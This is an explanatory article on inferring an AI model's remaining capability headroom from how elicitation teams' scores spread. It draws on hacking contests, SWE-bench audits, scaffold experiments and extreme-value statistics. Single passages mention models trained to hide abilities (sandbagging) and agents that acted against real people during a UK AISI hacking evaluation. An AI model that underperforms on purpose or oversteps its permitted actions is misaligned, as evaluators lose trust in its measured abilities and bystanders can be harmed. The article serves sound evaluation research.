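# Inferring an AI model's remaining capability headroom from the spread of scores across elicitation teams

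## What team scores can and cannot show about a model's ceiling

Elicitation is the work of getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Teams do this by rewriting prompts, giving the model tools such as a command line, building software around it, letting it compute for longer, or fine-tuning it (training it a little further on chosen examples). Two teams can therefore get quite different scores from the same model on the same test.

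Suppose several elicitation teams each try to get the best performance they can from the same model and report a score. The highest score shows that the model can do at least that well. It is less clear whether the other scores, and the overall spread, indicate anything about how much better the model could do. This matters because governments and AI companies test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and a low score is not reassuring if the testers did not try hard enough.

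### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Much of the work concerns the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop of steps. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command. The scaffold runs it, returns the output and prompts the model for the next action, until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built increasingly complex scaffolds for GPT-4, a model long since superseded (METR, 2024). The simplest gave the model only Bash and Python. The most complex had the model generate eight candidate actions at every step and used a fine-tuned copy of the model to pick one.

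The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measures and what better elicitation would bring out of the same model. On METR's 195 tasks, the raw GPT-4 had a success rate of 5%. The version OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions reached 30% with a similarly basic scaffold. METR's own improvements raised that to 38%, but this gain was too small to be statistically significant. Most of the visible gap closed through OpenAI's training, and METR still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

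The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in 2025. The protocol lists techniques such as prompts that encourage planning, external tools, scaffolds, picking the best of several candidate answers, and having several copies of the model criticise each other. It cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute. UK AISI's researchers work from a checklist: establish a baseline, run a pilot, fix egregious failures, exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, and report negative as well as positive results. But the institute also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says its methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, which is a good reason to expect competent teams to get different scores.

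### Why one team's score is a lower bound

A solved task shows that the model can do it in that scaffold, but an unsolved task shows much less, because either the model or the setup may be at fault. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a bug cut off the instructions, the model refused on ethical grounds, or it submitted an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. It is real if there is no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR concedes that even real failures may come from a scaffold that was not sophisticated enough, so examining failures carefully reduces the uncertainty about whether the model or the setup was at fault but does not eliminate it.

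More runs do not help much either. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe that current practice easily shows that a model can do something but rarely gives rigorous evidence that it cannot. They treat a claim of absence as a one-sided statistical test on independent trials. If a model fails all of 100 such trials, one can rule out a success rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to the prompt and scaffold used in those trials. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

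A team's score is a lower bound on the model's ability, provided the team earned it without luck, leaked answers or cheating. The score doesn't show how far the model's ability extends above it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that safety measures have to guard against more than the demonstrated abilities, "but we cannot be certain how far beyond". Comparing scores from several teams might give some indication of that gap.

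### Defining the ceiling

A model's ceiling, C(B, M), is the highest expected score it could reach on the test using any method in a permitted set M within a budget B. A method's expected score is its average over many repeat runs. The ceiling has no single value unless B and M are specified. Headroom is the ceiling minus the best score obtained so far.

A larger budget alone can raise the ceiling considerably. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) describes tests in which the institute and the security firm Irregular ran models on hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in UK AISI's case. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number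 of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. While this pattern holds, any ceiling below 100% applies only to a given budget. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), however, every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark. The institute suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work.

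Permission to fine-tune matters most. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability and then tried to recover it. Prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning recovered the most resistant model's ability. That model's ceiling is therefore much lower for teams that may not fine-tune. Which ceiling is relevant depends on the threat. METR points out in its guidelines that someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune it, while users of a well-guarded model can only try prompts and tools.

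Permissions also change over time. UK AISI used to give agents internet access in its hacking tests, to match the tools an attacker would have. It restricted that access after agents took action against real people during one evaluation, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026). Scores from before and after the change may reflect different ceilings.

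The permitted methods must never contain the answers, or the ceiling is trivially 100%. Tuning a prompt on the test tasks is a mild case of the same problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), therefore tells evaluators to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another. The network also notes that elicitation does not always aim at the upper bound. A team that set out to measure typical performance does not belong in a panel of teams that were trying for the maximum.

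Luck also affects scores. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, its expected score on that task is 0.3, but the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, which evaluators call pass@5, is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Whether pass@5 can count towards the ceiling depends on who picks the successful attempt. If the agent can identify it, for instance by running its own code, and the budget allows five attempts, then submitting the best of five is a legitimate method with an expected score of 0.83. If only a grader with the answer key can identify it, the 83% overstates what a user would get from a single submission.

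Finally, the teams must test the same model, served the same way. The network warns that one model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, because some providers shorten the context length or compress the weights. It also says testers should record whether the safeguards were on. These differences can be mistaken for differences in elicitation skill.

### A model of the scores

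With the ceiling fixed, each team's score breaks down as follows:

score = ceiling − shared shortfall − team shortfall + noise

or, for team i, Sᵢ = C − b − dᵢ + eᵢ.

The shared shortfall b is the part of the gap below the ceiling common to all teams, because they use the same tools, work to the same budgets or share beliefs about what is worth trying. The team shortfall dᵢ is the part that differs between teams, for example because of a bug in one scaffold, a week less work or a less experienced engineer. The noise eᵢ is the variation between runs when the same team repeats the same test with the same setup, and it averages zero.

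The definitions so far allow points to be shifted freely between the shared shortfall, b, and the team shortfall, dᵢ, so a convention is necessary. The team shortfall is measured from the best score that unlimited teams of the same kind would achieve. This score, C − b, is the reachable ceiling. The shared shortfall therefore depends on the population of teams as well as the AI model, and would be different for a population with different habits.

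The amount of noise depends on the tasks. On a test of 100 tasks, each of which the model solves 60% of the time, scores from independent single runs have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If the model always solves 60 of the tasks and never solves the other 40, the average score is still 60%, but there is no noise.

Suppose a model's ceiling is 80, all teams share a shortfall of 12, and the best team falls a further 5 short. Without noise, that team scores 63 and the headroom is 17. In general, the headroom equals the shared shortfall plus the best team's own shortfall, minus the effect of luck on its score. The spread (how far apart the scores lie) bears only on the last two, because subtracting one score from another cancels anything common to all of them.

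### Two invented panels

Imagine two panels of five teams, each panel working on a different model, with scores in percent:

- Tight panel: 61, 62, 62, 63, 63
- Wide panel: 30, 38, 45, 52, 63

The best score is 63 in both panels. The range is 2 points in the tight panel and 33 in the wide one, and the standard deviations are 0.8 and 12.7.

The intuitive reading is that the tight panel is near its ceiling, because five teams that worked separately and finished within two points of each other were probably all limited by the model. On the same reading, the wide panel still has room left, because elicitation evidently makes an enormous difference there, the teams have not converged, and the leader is 11 points ahead of the next team. A sixth team might well score higher.

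Each panel's scores fit a second explanation equally well. The teams in the tight panel may share a limitation that stops them all at a similar score below the model's ceiling. The wide panel may contain one skilled team already close to the ceiling and four novice teams whose low scores reflect only their inexperience. The table gives invented values for each explanation, with noise set to zero, and all four sets of values reproduce the scores exactly.

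| Panel | Story | Ceiling | Shared shortfall | Team shortfalls | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | All near the model's limit | 64 | 0 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Tight | All held back by the same thing | 90 | 26 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 27 |
| Wide | Even the best team has far to go | 80 | 0 | 50, 42, 35, 28, 17 | 17 |
| Wide | One skilled team among novices | 64 | 0 | 34, 26, 19, 12, 1 | 1 |

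Both rival explanations are plausible. UK AISI's work on token budgets provides a real example of a limitation shared across teams. Evaluators had sensibly capped budgets because older models levelled off early and extra tokens mostly added cost. But models from November 2025 onwards could productively use 10 to 50 times the field's typical budget. Five teams that kept to the usual cap could have reported similar scores, all well below what the model would achieve with the larger budget.

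Novice teams may score low because, as METR concluded from its experience with two open-source agents of the time, it is easy to worsen a model's performance by accident. The agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's deliberately simple scaffold running the same model. Low scores of this kind widen the spread across teams but are almost no evidence of how much more the best team could elicit.

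### What the inference would be for

Comparing scores across teams would mainly help in judging whether evaluators tried hard enough to elicit a dangerous capability. METR's guidelines already include a small version of this check, in which evaluators declare that they do not think another team could significantly improve on their score, and ideally a second team then tries. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, has similar requirements. Developers who sign must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk. In most cases they must also bring in independent outside evaluators, so that more than one team works on the model.

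Compliance is difficult to check because developers mostly publish descriptions of their effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point. The framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but did not show that these would match what an attacker would do. Unlike a list of techniques, scores from several teams would be evidence of results.

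For a safety evaluation, the ceiling that matters is what an attacker could get the model to do. UK AISI notes that malicious actors vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, and each combination implies a different budget and set of methods. Mistaking closely grouped team scores for the model's limit is more serious than wrongly inferring headroom from widely spread ones, because the first mistake may clear a model that is more dangerous than its scores suggest, while the second leads to extra testing.

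UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest simulated network attack, run with the models' cyber safeguards off. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so they have no headroom left on that test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If four more teams had tried GPT-5.6 Sol and also failed every time, there would be no spread across the five teams' scores, and the zeros could mean either that the model cannot do the task or that all five teams lacked the same elicitation technique.

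## Measured spreads when many teams use the same model

Measuring the spread between elicitation teams properly requires several teams to work separately on the same model and tasks with the same budget, and to repeat their runs so that an analyst can separate skill from luck. Published data fall short of this. Contests and public leaderboards have separate teams, but the teams choose their own models. Controlled experiments fix the model, but a single research group usually runs all the scaffolds, often without tuning them.

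### Two hacking contests

In March 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, invited AI agents to two contests on the platform of the security-training company Hack The Box. Both were capture-the-flag contests, in which each challenge hides a short string (the flag) that a player can find only by breaking a cipher, a program or a computer system. AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. Cyber Apocalypse lasted from 21 to 26 March and had 62 challenges of many kinds. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report how many challenges each agent solved:

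| Agent | Who ran it | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics, a security company | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | A frontier AI lab | 19 | – |
| imperturbable | An independent entrant | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | An independent entrant | 14 | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
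| Palisade Aider | Palisade | – | 3 |

Palisade ran two of the seven agents in the first contest and three of the four in the second, so the first panel contains six teams and the second contains two.

In AI vs. Humans, the range is 25 percentage points and the standard deviation is about 12. But the test was too easy to separate the leaders. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their scaffold, imperturbable's developer spent 17, and Palisade only gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt about hacking contests. All three solved 19 challenges. They were ranked only by speed, which depends on chance events. Anthropic, for example, started its entry 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment.

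Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves. Palisade's list of seven is better for calculations because it gives every agent's name and score. According to Hack The Box, the AI teams together missed only one challenge, so all the agents with 19 solves must have solved the same 19. The union score, which is the share of tasks solved by at least one team, was therefore 95%, the same as the best single score. The remaining challenge was solvable, since 19 human teams solved all 20.

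In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI scored 32% and Palisade's agents scored 8%, 5% and 3%, a range of 29 percentage points. Palisade's agents all did badly because their software was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Without CAI, the remaining scores would have been within five percentage points of each other, and anyone who took that agreement as a sign of the limit of AI agents at the time would have been badly wrong.

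CAI's score was also not an upper limit on what it could do. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team stopped the agent after three hours in both contests. It ranked 22nd in Cyber Apocalypse at that point, but finished 859th because other teams continued for days. The paper gives its score as 30 of 77 flags, while Palisade gives it as 20 of 62 challenges, some of which had more than one flag. A later paper by the same group, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), reports both 30 flags and 20 challenges for the same three hours. The score to compare with the other three agents' is 20 of 62, because theirs also count challenges.

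Teams in both contests chose their own models, which Petrov and Volkov do not list. CAI ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which its developers chose after testing several models on 23 other challenges. In that test, the same scaffold solved 19 challenges with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14 with OpenAI's o3-mini and 10 with the best open-weight model. Changing only the model moved the score by up to 39 percentage points, more than the range in either contest, so the contest ranges cannot be attributed to elicitation skill.

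### The SWE-bench leaderboard

Software engineering has a much larger public record. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from GitHub projects. An agent has to write a code change that resolves each issue, and the change is checked by running the project's tests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, audited 254 submissions to four versions of SWE-bench, 134 of them to Verified. They used the maintainers' published verdicts for each submission on each task and ran no models themselves. The verdicts form a solve matrix, a table with one row per team and one column per task that shows which tasks each team solved.

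The audit was observational, so it grouped submissions by the model named in their own descriptions. Only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions had a single usable model tag, and Liu and colleagues standardised the tags by hand. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the highest and lowest scores was 78 tasks, or 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks (34% to 63%) across nine scaffolds. The gap was 99 tasks across eight scaffolds for Claude Sonnet 4 and 78 tasks across six for GPT-4o.

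These are the closest thing in the public record to several teams working on the same model, but the teams did not work under equal conditions. They submitted at different times between 2023 and 2025, so later teams could learn from earlier ones. Their budgets, engineering effort and access to the model also varied. Some of the tags lack a release date, so one tag may cover more than one version of a model.

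Repeat submissions show how much a score can depend on date and effort. Five combinations of scaffold and model appeared more than once, with ranges of 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. The median, 27 tasks, is 5.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues treat the median as a floor for the variation to expect from repetition, but it includes real improvements as well as noise, because teams changed their scaffolds between submissions. The largest range came from epam-ai-run, an agent that scored 198, 277 and 314 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those three submissions cover more than three quarters of the range across all nine scaffolds that used that model. A team's shortfall in the model of scores can therefore shrink considerably between submissions.

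Noise alone can produce differences about as large as the median repeat. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which scores from ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

### Which tasks the teams solved

Unlike the scores, the solve matrix shows which tasks each submission solved. The top two submissions each solved 396 tasks, but not all the same ones, and together they solved 414. The top ten together solved 449.

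| Submissions included | Solved by all | Solved by at least one | Solved by none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 414 | 86 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 440 | 60 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 449 | 51 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 459 | 41 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 465 | 35 |

The top ten submissions together solve 53 more tasks than the best submission alone, and the top fifty solve only 16 more than the top ten. At least 30 tasks are unsolved by all 134 submissions. In the audit, 32 tasks had the same result for every submission, and at most two of those can be tasks that everyone solved, because the weakest submission solved only two.

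The gap between the top ten submissions' union score (89.8%) and the best single score (79.2%) does not measure any model's headroom. The ten submissions did not all use the same model, so a task that only one of them solved may be one that only its model can solve. Each submission was also run only once, so some of the extra tasks were solved by luck.

Liu and colleagues measured the overlap with a nesting coefficient. If A is the set of tasks the stronger submission solved and B is the set the weaker one solved, the coefficient is

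|A ∩ B| / |B|,

the share of the weaker submission's solved tasks that the stronger one also solved. A value of 1 means that the weaker submission solved nothing new. For the top two, the coefficient is 378/396, or 0.955. Among the 16 submissions that solved at least 370 tasks, the median was 0.935. If each submission had solved a random selection of tasks, the expected value would have been 0.774, roughly the stronger submission's overall score.

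The excess over 0.774 could arise even if the teams shared no methods, because the random baseline treats all tasks as equally hard. Even teams with nothing in common would tend to solve the same easy tasks and miss the same hard ones. Difficulty does seem to explain part of the overlap. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated that a person would need under 15 minutes for 49% of the tasks that all top-ten submissions solved, compared with 14% of those that none solved. That 14% is about seven tasks, which may be faulty or may require something that all ten agents lacked.

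The matrix also shows how large a difference between teams must be before one can trust it. Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring submissions in the top thirty using McNemar's test, which ignores tasks where both submissions succeeded or both failed and checks whether one submission succeeded on more of the remaining tasks than chance would explain. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. The median pair disagreed on 61 tasks but had scores only one task apart. With 61 disagreements, a significant difference would require a lead of about 1.96 × √61, or 15 tasks. That is 3 percentage points, while the top thirty span only 8.8.

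Submissions whose scores do not differ significantly may still differ in quality. The same significance test found differences between 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores. But gaps between neighbouring top scores on the 500-task version are mostly uninformative, which matters for any method that estimates a ceiling from the gap between the best and second-best team.

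### Experiments that hold the model fixed

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran a small comparison in which only the scaffold changed. They used tau-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer, and the four scaffolds that come with it. Each of three models attempted the same 15 retail tasks once with each scaffold. The scores are the average reward per task, on a scale from 0 to 1:

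| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

The largest shift was GPT-4o's, from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of 0.267, or four tasks. When the experimenters reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks from noise alone. None of the three models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst scaffold. The react scaffold was the worst for all three, which is weak evidence of a real effect, since noise alone would produce that result about one time in sixteen. The few-shot scores call for extra caution because other researchers found that the example file for tau-bench's airline tasks overlaps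 with the test. However, these were retail tasks, and the 0.267 shift does not involve the few-shot scaffold.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, which surveys reports in which the model stayed the same and the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. On Verified, Grok 4 went from 58.6% to between 72% and 75% when its developer's own scaffold replaced a public one. The biggest difference was nearly 48 points, for OpenAI's o4-mini on a smaller version of Verified.

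The survey supports a position paper and is not a random sample of scaffold changes. People who change a scaffold and gain nothing have little reason to publish, so the typical effect is probably smaller than these examples suggest.

The same paper includes a controlled experiment that ran each combination of three models and three scaffolds twice on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The design contributed a lot to both results. The researchers reduced the differences between models by picking ones with nearly equal scores on another leaderboard, and they increased the differences between scaffolds by building the weakest one without retries, error recovery or compression of the conversation history. That scaffold resembles the novice teams in the invented wide panel. The two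 scores for each combination differ by at most one task, which is surprisingly close. If a rerun changed the outcome on 7% of tasks, two scores on 100 tasks would typically differ by two or three points.

Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models through three widely used scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered the outcome on 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, they could bound eight of twelve differences between scaffolds to within 5 points.

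OpenCode was an exception with two models. It scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not let the model continue after a response reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. A scaffold can therefore have a large shortfall with one model and none with another, so a team's record with earlier models may be a poor guide to its shortfall on a new one.

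A few badly matched scaffolds can account for most of the range in a model's scores. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of seven scaffolds and ten models once on 274 office and programming tasks. For nine models, the range across scaffolds was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, but only 6.8 without the two scaffolds responsible for most of the difference. Liu and Han cite another study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

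It is unclear whether spreads shrink as models improve. Yao and colleagues found less variation across scaffolds for models with higher average scores, with a rank correlation of −0.76. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found something similar on SWE-bench Verified, where the more complex SWE-agent beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4. But in *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, the strong Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92% of tasks with one scaffold and 70% with another, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point.

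Whether the model or the scaffold matters more depends on how much the models and scaffolds being compared differ. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that scores ranged 5.2 times as widely across models as across scaffolds, whereas in the experiment with three closely matched models, scores varied more across scaffolds.

### What each data set can support

The data sets differ most in whether separate teams did the work and whether those teams had the same model:

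| Data | Separate teams | Same model | Reruns of an unchanged agent | Range of scores, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 6 | No | No | 25 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 2 | No | No | 29 |
| SWE-bench same-model groups | Yes, at different dates | By tag only | No | 15.6 (median) |
| tau-bench comparison | No | Yes | One | 20 to 27 |
| Liu and Han | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly within 5 |
| Harness-Bench | No | Yes | No | 5 to 9.5 for nine of ten models |

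The contest entries differ in model, effort and running time. The entries within each SWE-bench group use mostly the same model but still differ in effort and date. The experiments remove all three differences, but they also leave out much of what an elicitation team does, since nobody spent weeks adapting the scaffolds to the model and the tasks.

The experiments probably understate how far apart separate teams would finish, and the SWE-bench groups probably overstate the spread for teams working at the same time with the same budget. For competent teams on a coding test, a reasonable guess is a range of 5 to 16 points, though it may occasionally be much larger when a scaffold and a model fit badly. Reruns alone can account for up to 6 of those points.

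## How far the best of several teams is expected to fall short

If competent teams finish 5 to 16 points apart on the same model, the best of them may still fall short of the reachable ceiling. The size of the gap depends on the number of teams and on how rare scores near the ceiling are. The calculation in this section assumes a known ceiling and works out the expected best score, which is easier than inferring the ceiling from the scores. It covers only the team shortfall, not the shared shortfall.

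### The best of n scores

Statisticians call a panel's scores, sorted from lowest to highest, its order statistics. Suppose each team's score is an independent draw from the same distribution, and F(x) is the probability that one team scores below x. The best of n scores is below x only if all n scores are, so

P(best of n < x) = F(x)ⁿ.

If each team has a 0.7 probability of scoring below 60, for example, the probability that seven independent teams all do so is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. Teams that share tools are not fully independent, so n of them count as fewer than n independent teams.

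The expected shortfall also depends on the shape of F near the reachable ceiling. Let the width, w, be the distance from the reachable ceiling down to the lowest score a team could get. The tail exponent, α, describes how rare near-ceiling scores are. The chance that one team finishes within a distance t of the reachable ceiling is

P(shortfall ≤ t) = (t/w)^α.

With α = 1, every score within the width is equally likely. With α = 2, a team reaches the top tenth of the width 1% of the time, and with α = 5 it does so once in 100,000 attempts.

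The best team's shortfall exceeds t only if every team's does, which has probability (1 − (t/w)^α)ⁿ. Integrating this probability from 0 to w gives the mean:

expected shortfall of the best team = w × Γ(1 + 1/α) Γ(n + 1) / Γ(n + 1 + 1/α).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, with Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole numbers. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for the tuning of neural networks. When α = 1, the formula reduces to w/(n + 1), because n random scores divide the width into n + 1 gaps of equal expected size and the top gap is the shortfall. For large n, the shortfall shrinks roughly as n^(−1/α).

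The table gives the expected shortfall of the best team as a percentage of the width:

| Teams | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 46% | 71% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 32% | 61% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 19% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 8.8% | 37% |

If the reachable ceiling is 80 and the width is 40 points, the expected best score of seven teams is 75 when α is 1, about 67 when α is 2, and between 55 and 56 when α is 5.

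In a large panel, doubling the number of teams closes about half of the remaining gap when α = 1, but only 13% of it when α = 5. So new teams may raise the best score very little even when half the width still lies above it. The average gap shrinks to a tenth of the width with 9 teams when α = 1, 78 when α = 2 and about 65,000 when α = 5.

A high α also pulls the scores together, because most teams finish near the bottom of the width. The expected range of seven scores is 75% of the width when α = 1 and 36% when α = 5, yet the best team is about five times as far from the reachable ceiling when α = 5. So a tight spread can occur with a large shortfall even if the teams share no limitation.

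The power law does not have to hold over the whole width. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the formal condition, which concerns only scores close to the upper limit R. If f is the probability density of the scores, then

(R − x) f(x) / (1 − F(x))

must approach a positive number as x approaches R, and that number is α. Teams that finish far below R contribute almost nothing to the best score. If only half of all teams get into the region where the power law holds, a panel of 20 performs roughly like a panel of ten.

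### Why a normal distribution cannot answer the question

A normal distribution (the bell curve) has no upper limit for the best team to fall short of, although it is the obvious one to fit when analysts summarise scores with a mean and a standard deviation, as they often do. The expected best of n draws keeps rising with n and exceeds the mean by roughly σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation. *Computational cost for determining an approximate global minimum* (2019) derives this growth for random search. With a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, the expected best score is 66.8 for seven teams, 72.5 for 100 and 84.3 for a million. With enough teams it would pass 100%, which is impossible on a real test. A uniform distribution does have an upper limit, and the expected gap between it and the best score shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

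A normal distribution can still help predict what a few more teams would add. Going from seven teams to fourteen raises the expected best score from 1.35 to 1.70 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 1.8 points in this example. That prediction depends mostly on the range where teams have already scored, while the ceiling depends on the range above it.

### Where the tail exponent could come from

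In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) give a reason to expect particular values of α. They study random search, in which a researcher draws hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate) at random, trains a model with each draw and keeps the best result. The same argument can be applied to elicitation by treating each team's setup as a point in a d-dimensional space, with one dimension for each design choice that affects the score.

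At the best point, a small change in any direction makes almost no difference to the score, because the surface is flat at its peak. Further away the loss is roughly quadratic, so a setup twice as far from the best one loses four times as many points. The setups that fall short by at most t therefore fill an ellipsoid whose radius in every direction is proportional to √t. Its volume is proportional to (√t)^d, or t^(d/2). A random setup lands inside the ellipsoid with a probability proportional to that volume, which means that

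α = d/2.

Two design choices give α = 1, four give α = 2 and ten give α = 5. Only effective choices count. If a setting makes no difference to the score, all its values are equally good and it does not make good setups any rarer. (In the paper's own notation, γ is the effective number of hyperparameters and α is the best possible score, so the tail exponent appears as γ/2.)

In a 1981 paper, the statistician Laurens de Haan recommended setting the exponent α to d/2, where d is the number of dimensions. De Carvalho (2011) follows this rule in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (2021) separately proves that the expected gap left by random search shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/d), which equals n^(−1/α) when α = d/2.

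The argument assumes a smooth peak inside the space of permitted setups, but some elicitation choices do not have one. UK AISI found that success on hacking tasks kept rising with the token budget, so the best permitted budget for those tasks is the largest. Scores start falling as soon as a team uses less than that, with no flat region around the best value. A choice like this adds 1 to α instead of the usual ½, unless every team uses the full budget, in which case it adds nothing.

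Yes-or-no choices, such as whether to give the agent a debugger, have no slope. If three such choices must all be right and teams make each one by coin toss, one team in eight gets all three right on average, and there is a 39% chance that none of seven teams does.

### What tuning experiments found

Researchers plotted the best score against effort before this theory existed. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) credit Dodge and colleagues' work from 2019 onwards with developing the tuning curve, which shows the best score so far after each round of search. The aim was to compare methods fairly, since a method can look better only because its inventors tuned it for longer.

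Small samples can be misleading. Using earlier data on two kinds of text classifier, Lourie and colleagues drew two samples of 25 search rounds each. The resulting curves differed on whether one classifier ever overtook the other, and the problem was not visible in either curve alone. They therefore put confidence bands around the curves, using the relation F(x)ⁿ and no assumption about the shape of F. Most panels would have far fewer than 25 elicitation teams.

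In their 2025 experiments, Lourie and colleagues tested the quadratic theory by training 1,024 models with random settings in each of three cases: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning the language model DeBERTaV3 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and training the image classifier ResNet18. Each search varied five to eight settings. In all three cases, a quadratic surface with normally distributed noise fitted the best scores closely and stayed inside the data's 95% confidence bands. The quadratic region was large, covering the best 34% to 57% of runs.

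Few of the settings mattered. In further searches, three image classifiers were each estimated to have two effective hyperparameters, which corresponds to α = 1. Two versions of DeBERTa had only one, which corresponds to α = ½. When α = ½, the formula reduces to 2w/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the expected shortfall after seven random draws is less than 3% of the width.

To test extrapolation, the researchers took 48 of the 1,024 runs in each case, fitted the quadratic model to them and compared its predictions with the full set. The bands that assumed no particular shape became uninformative after 8 rounds, whereas the quadratic bands extended past 48. The quadratic bands also contained the true curve wherever the other bands did. The central estimates improved much less. When the 48 runs were unrepresentative, the fitted curve was wrong in much the same way as the raw data. The theory mainly narrowed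 the range of uncertainty, and this required 48 independent draws.

These data were also far less noisy than agent scores. When the researchers retrained ResNet18 128 times with the same settings, its error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, except with the poorer settings. An agent's score from a single run on 100 tasks can have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, about 40 times as large. The shortfall formula does not account for noise, so if the best score was partly luck, it would hide part of the shortfall.

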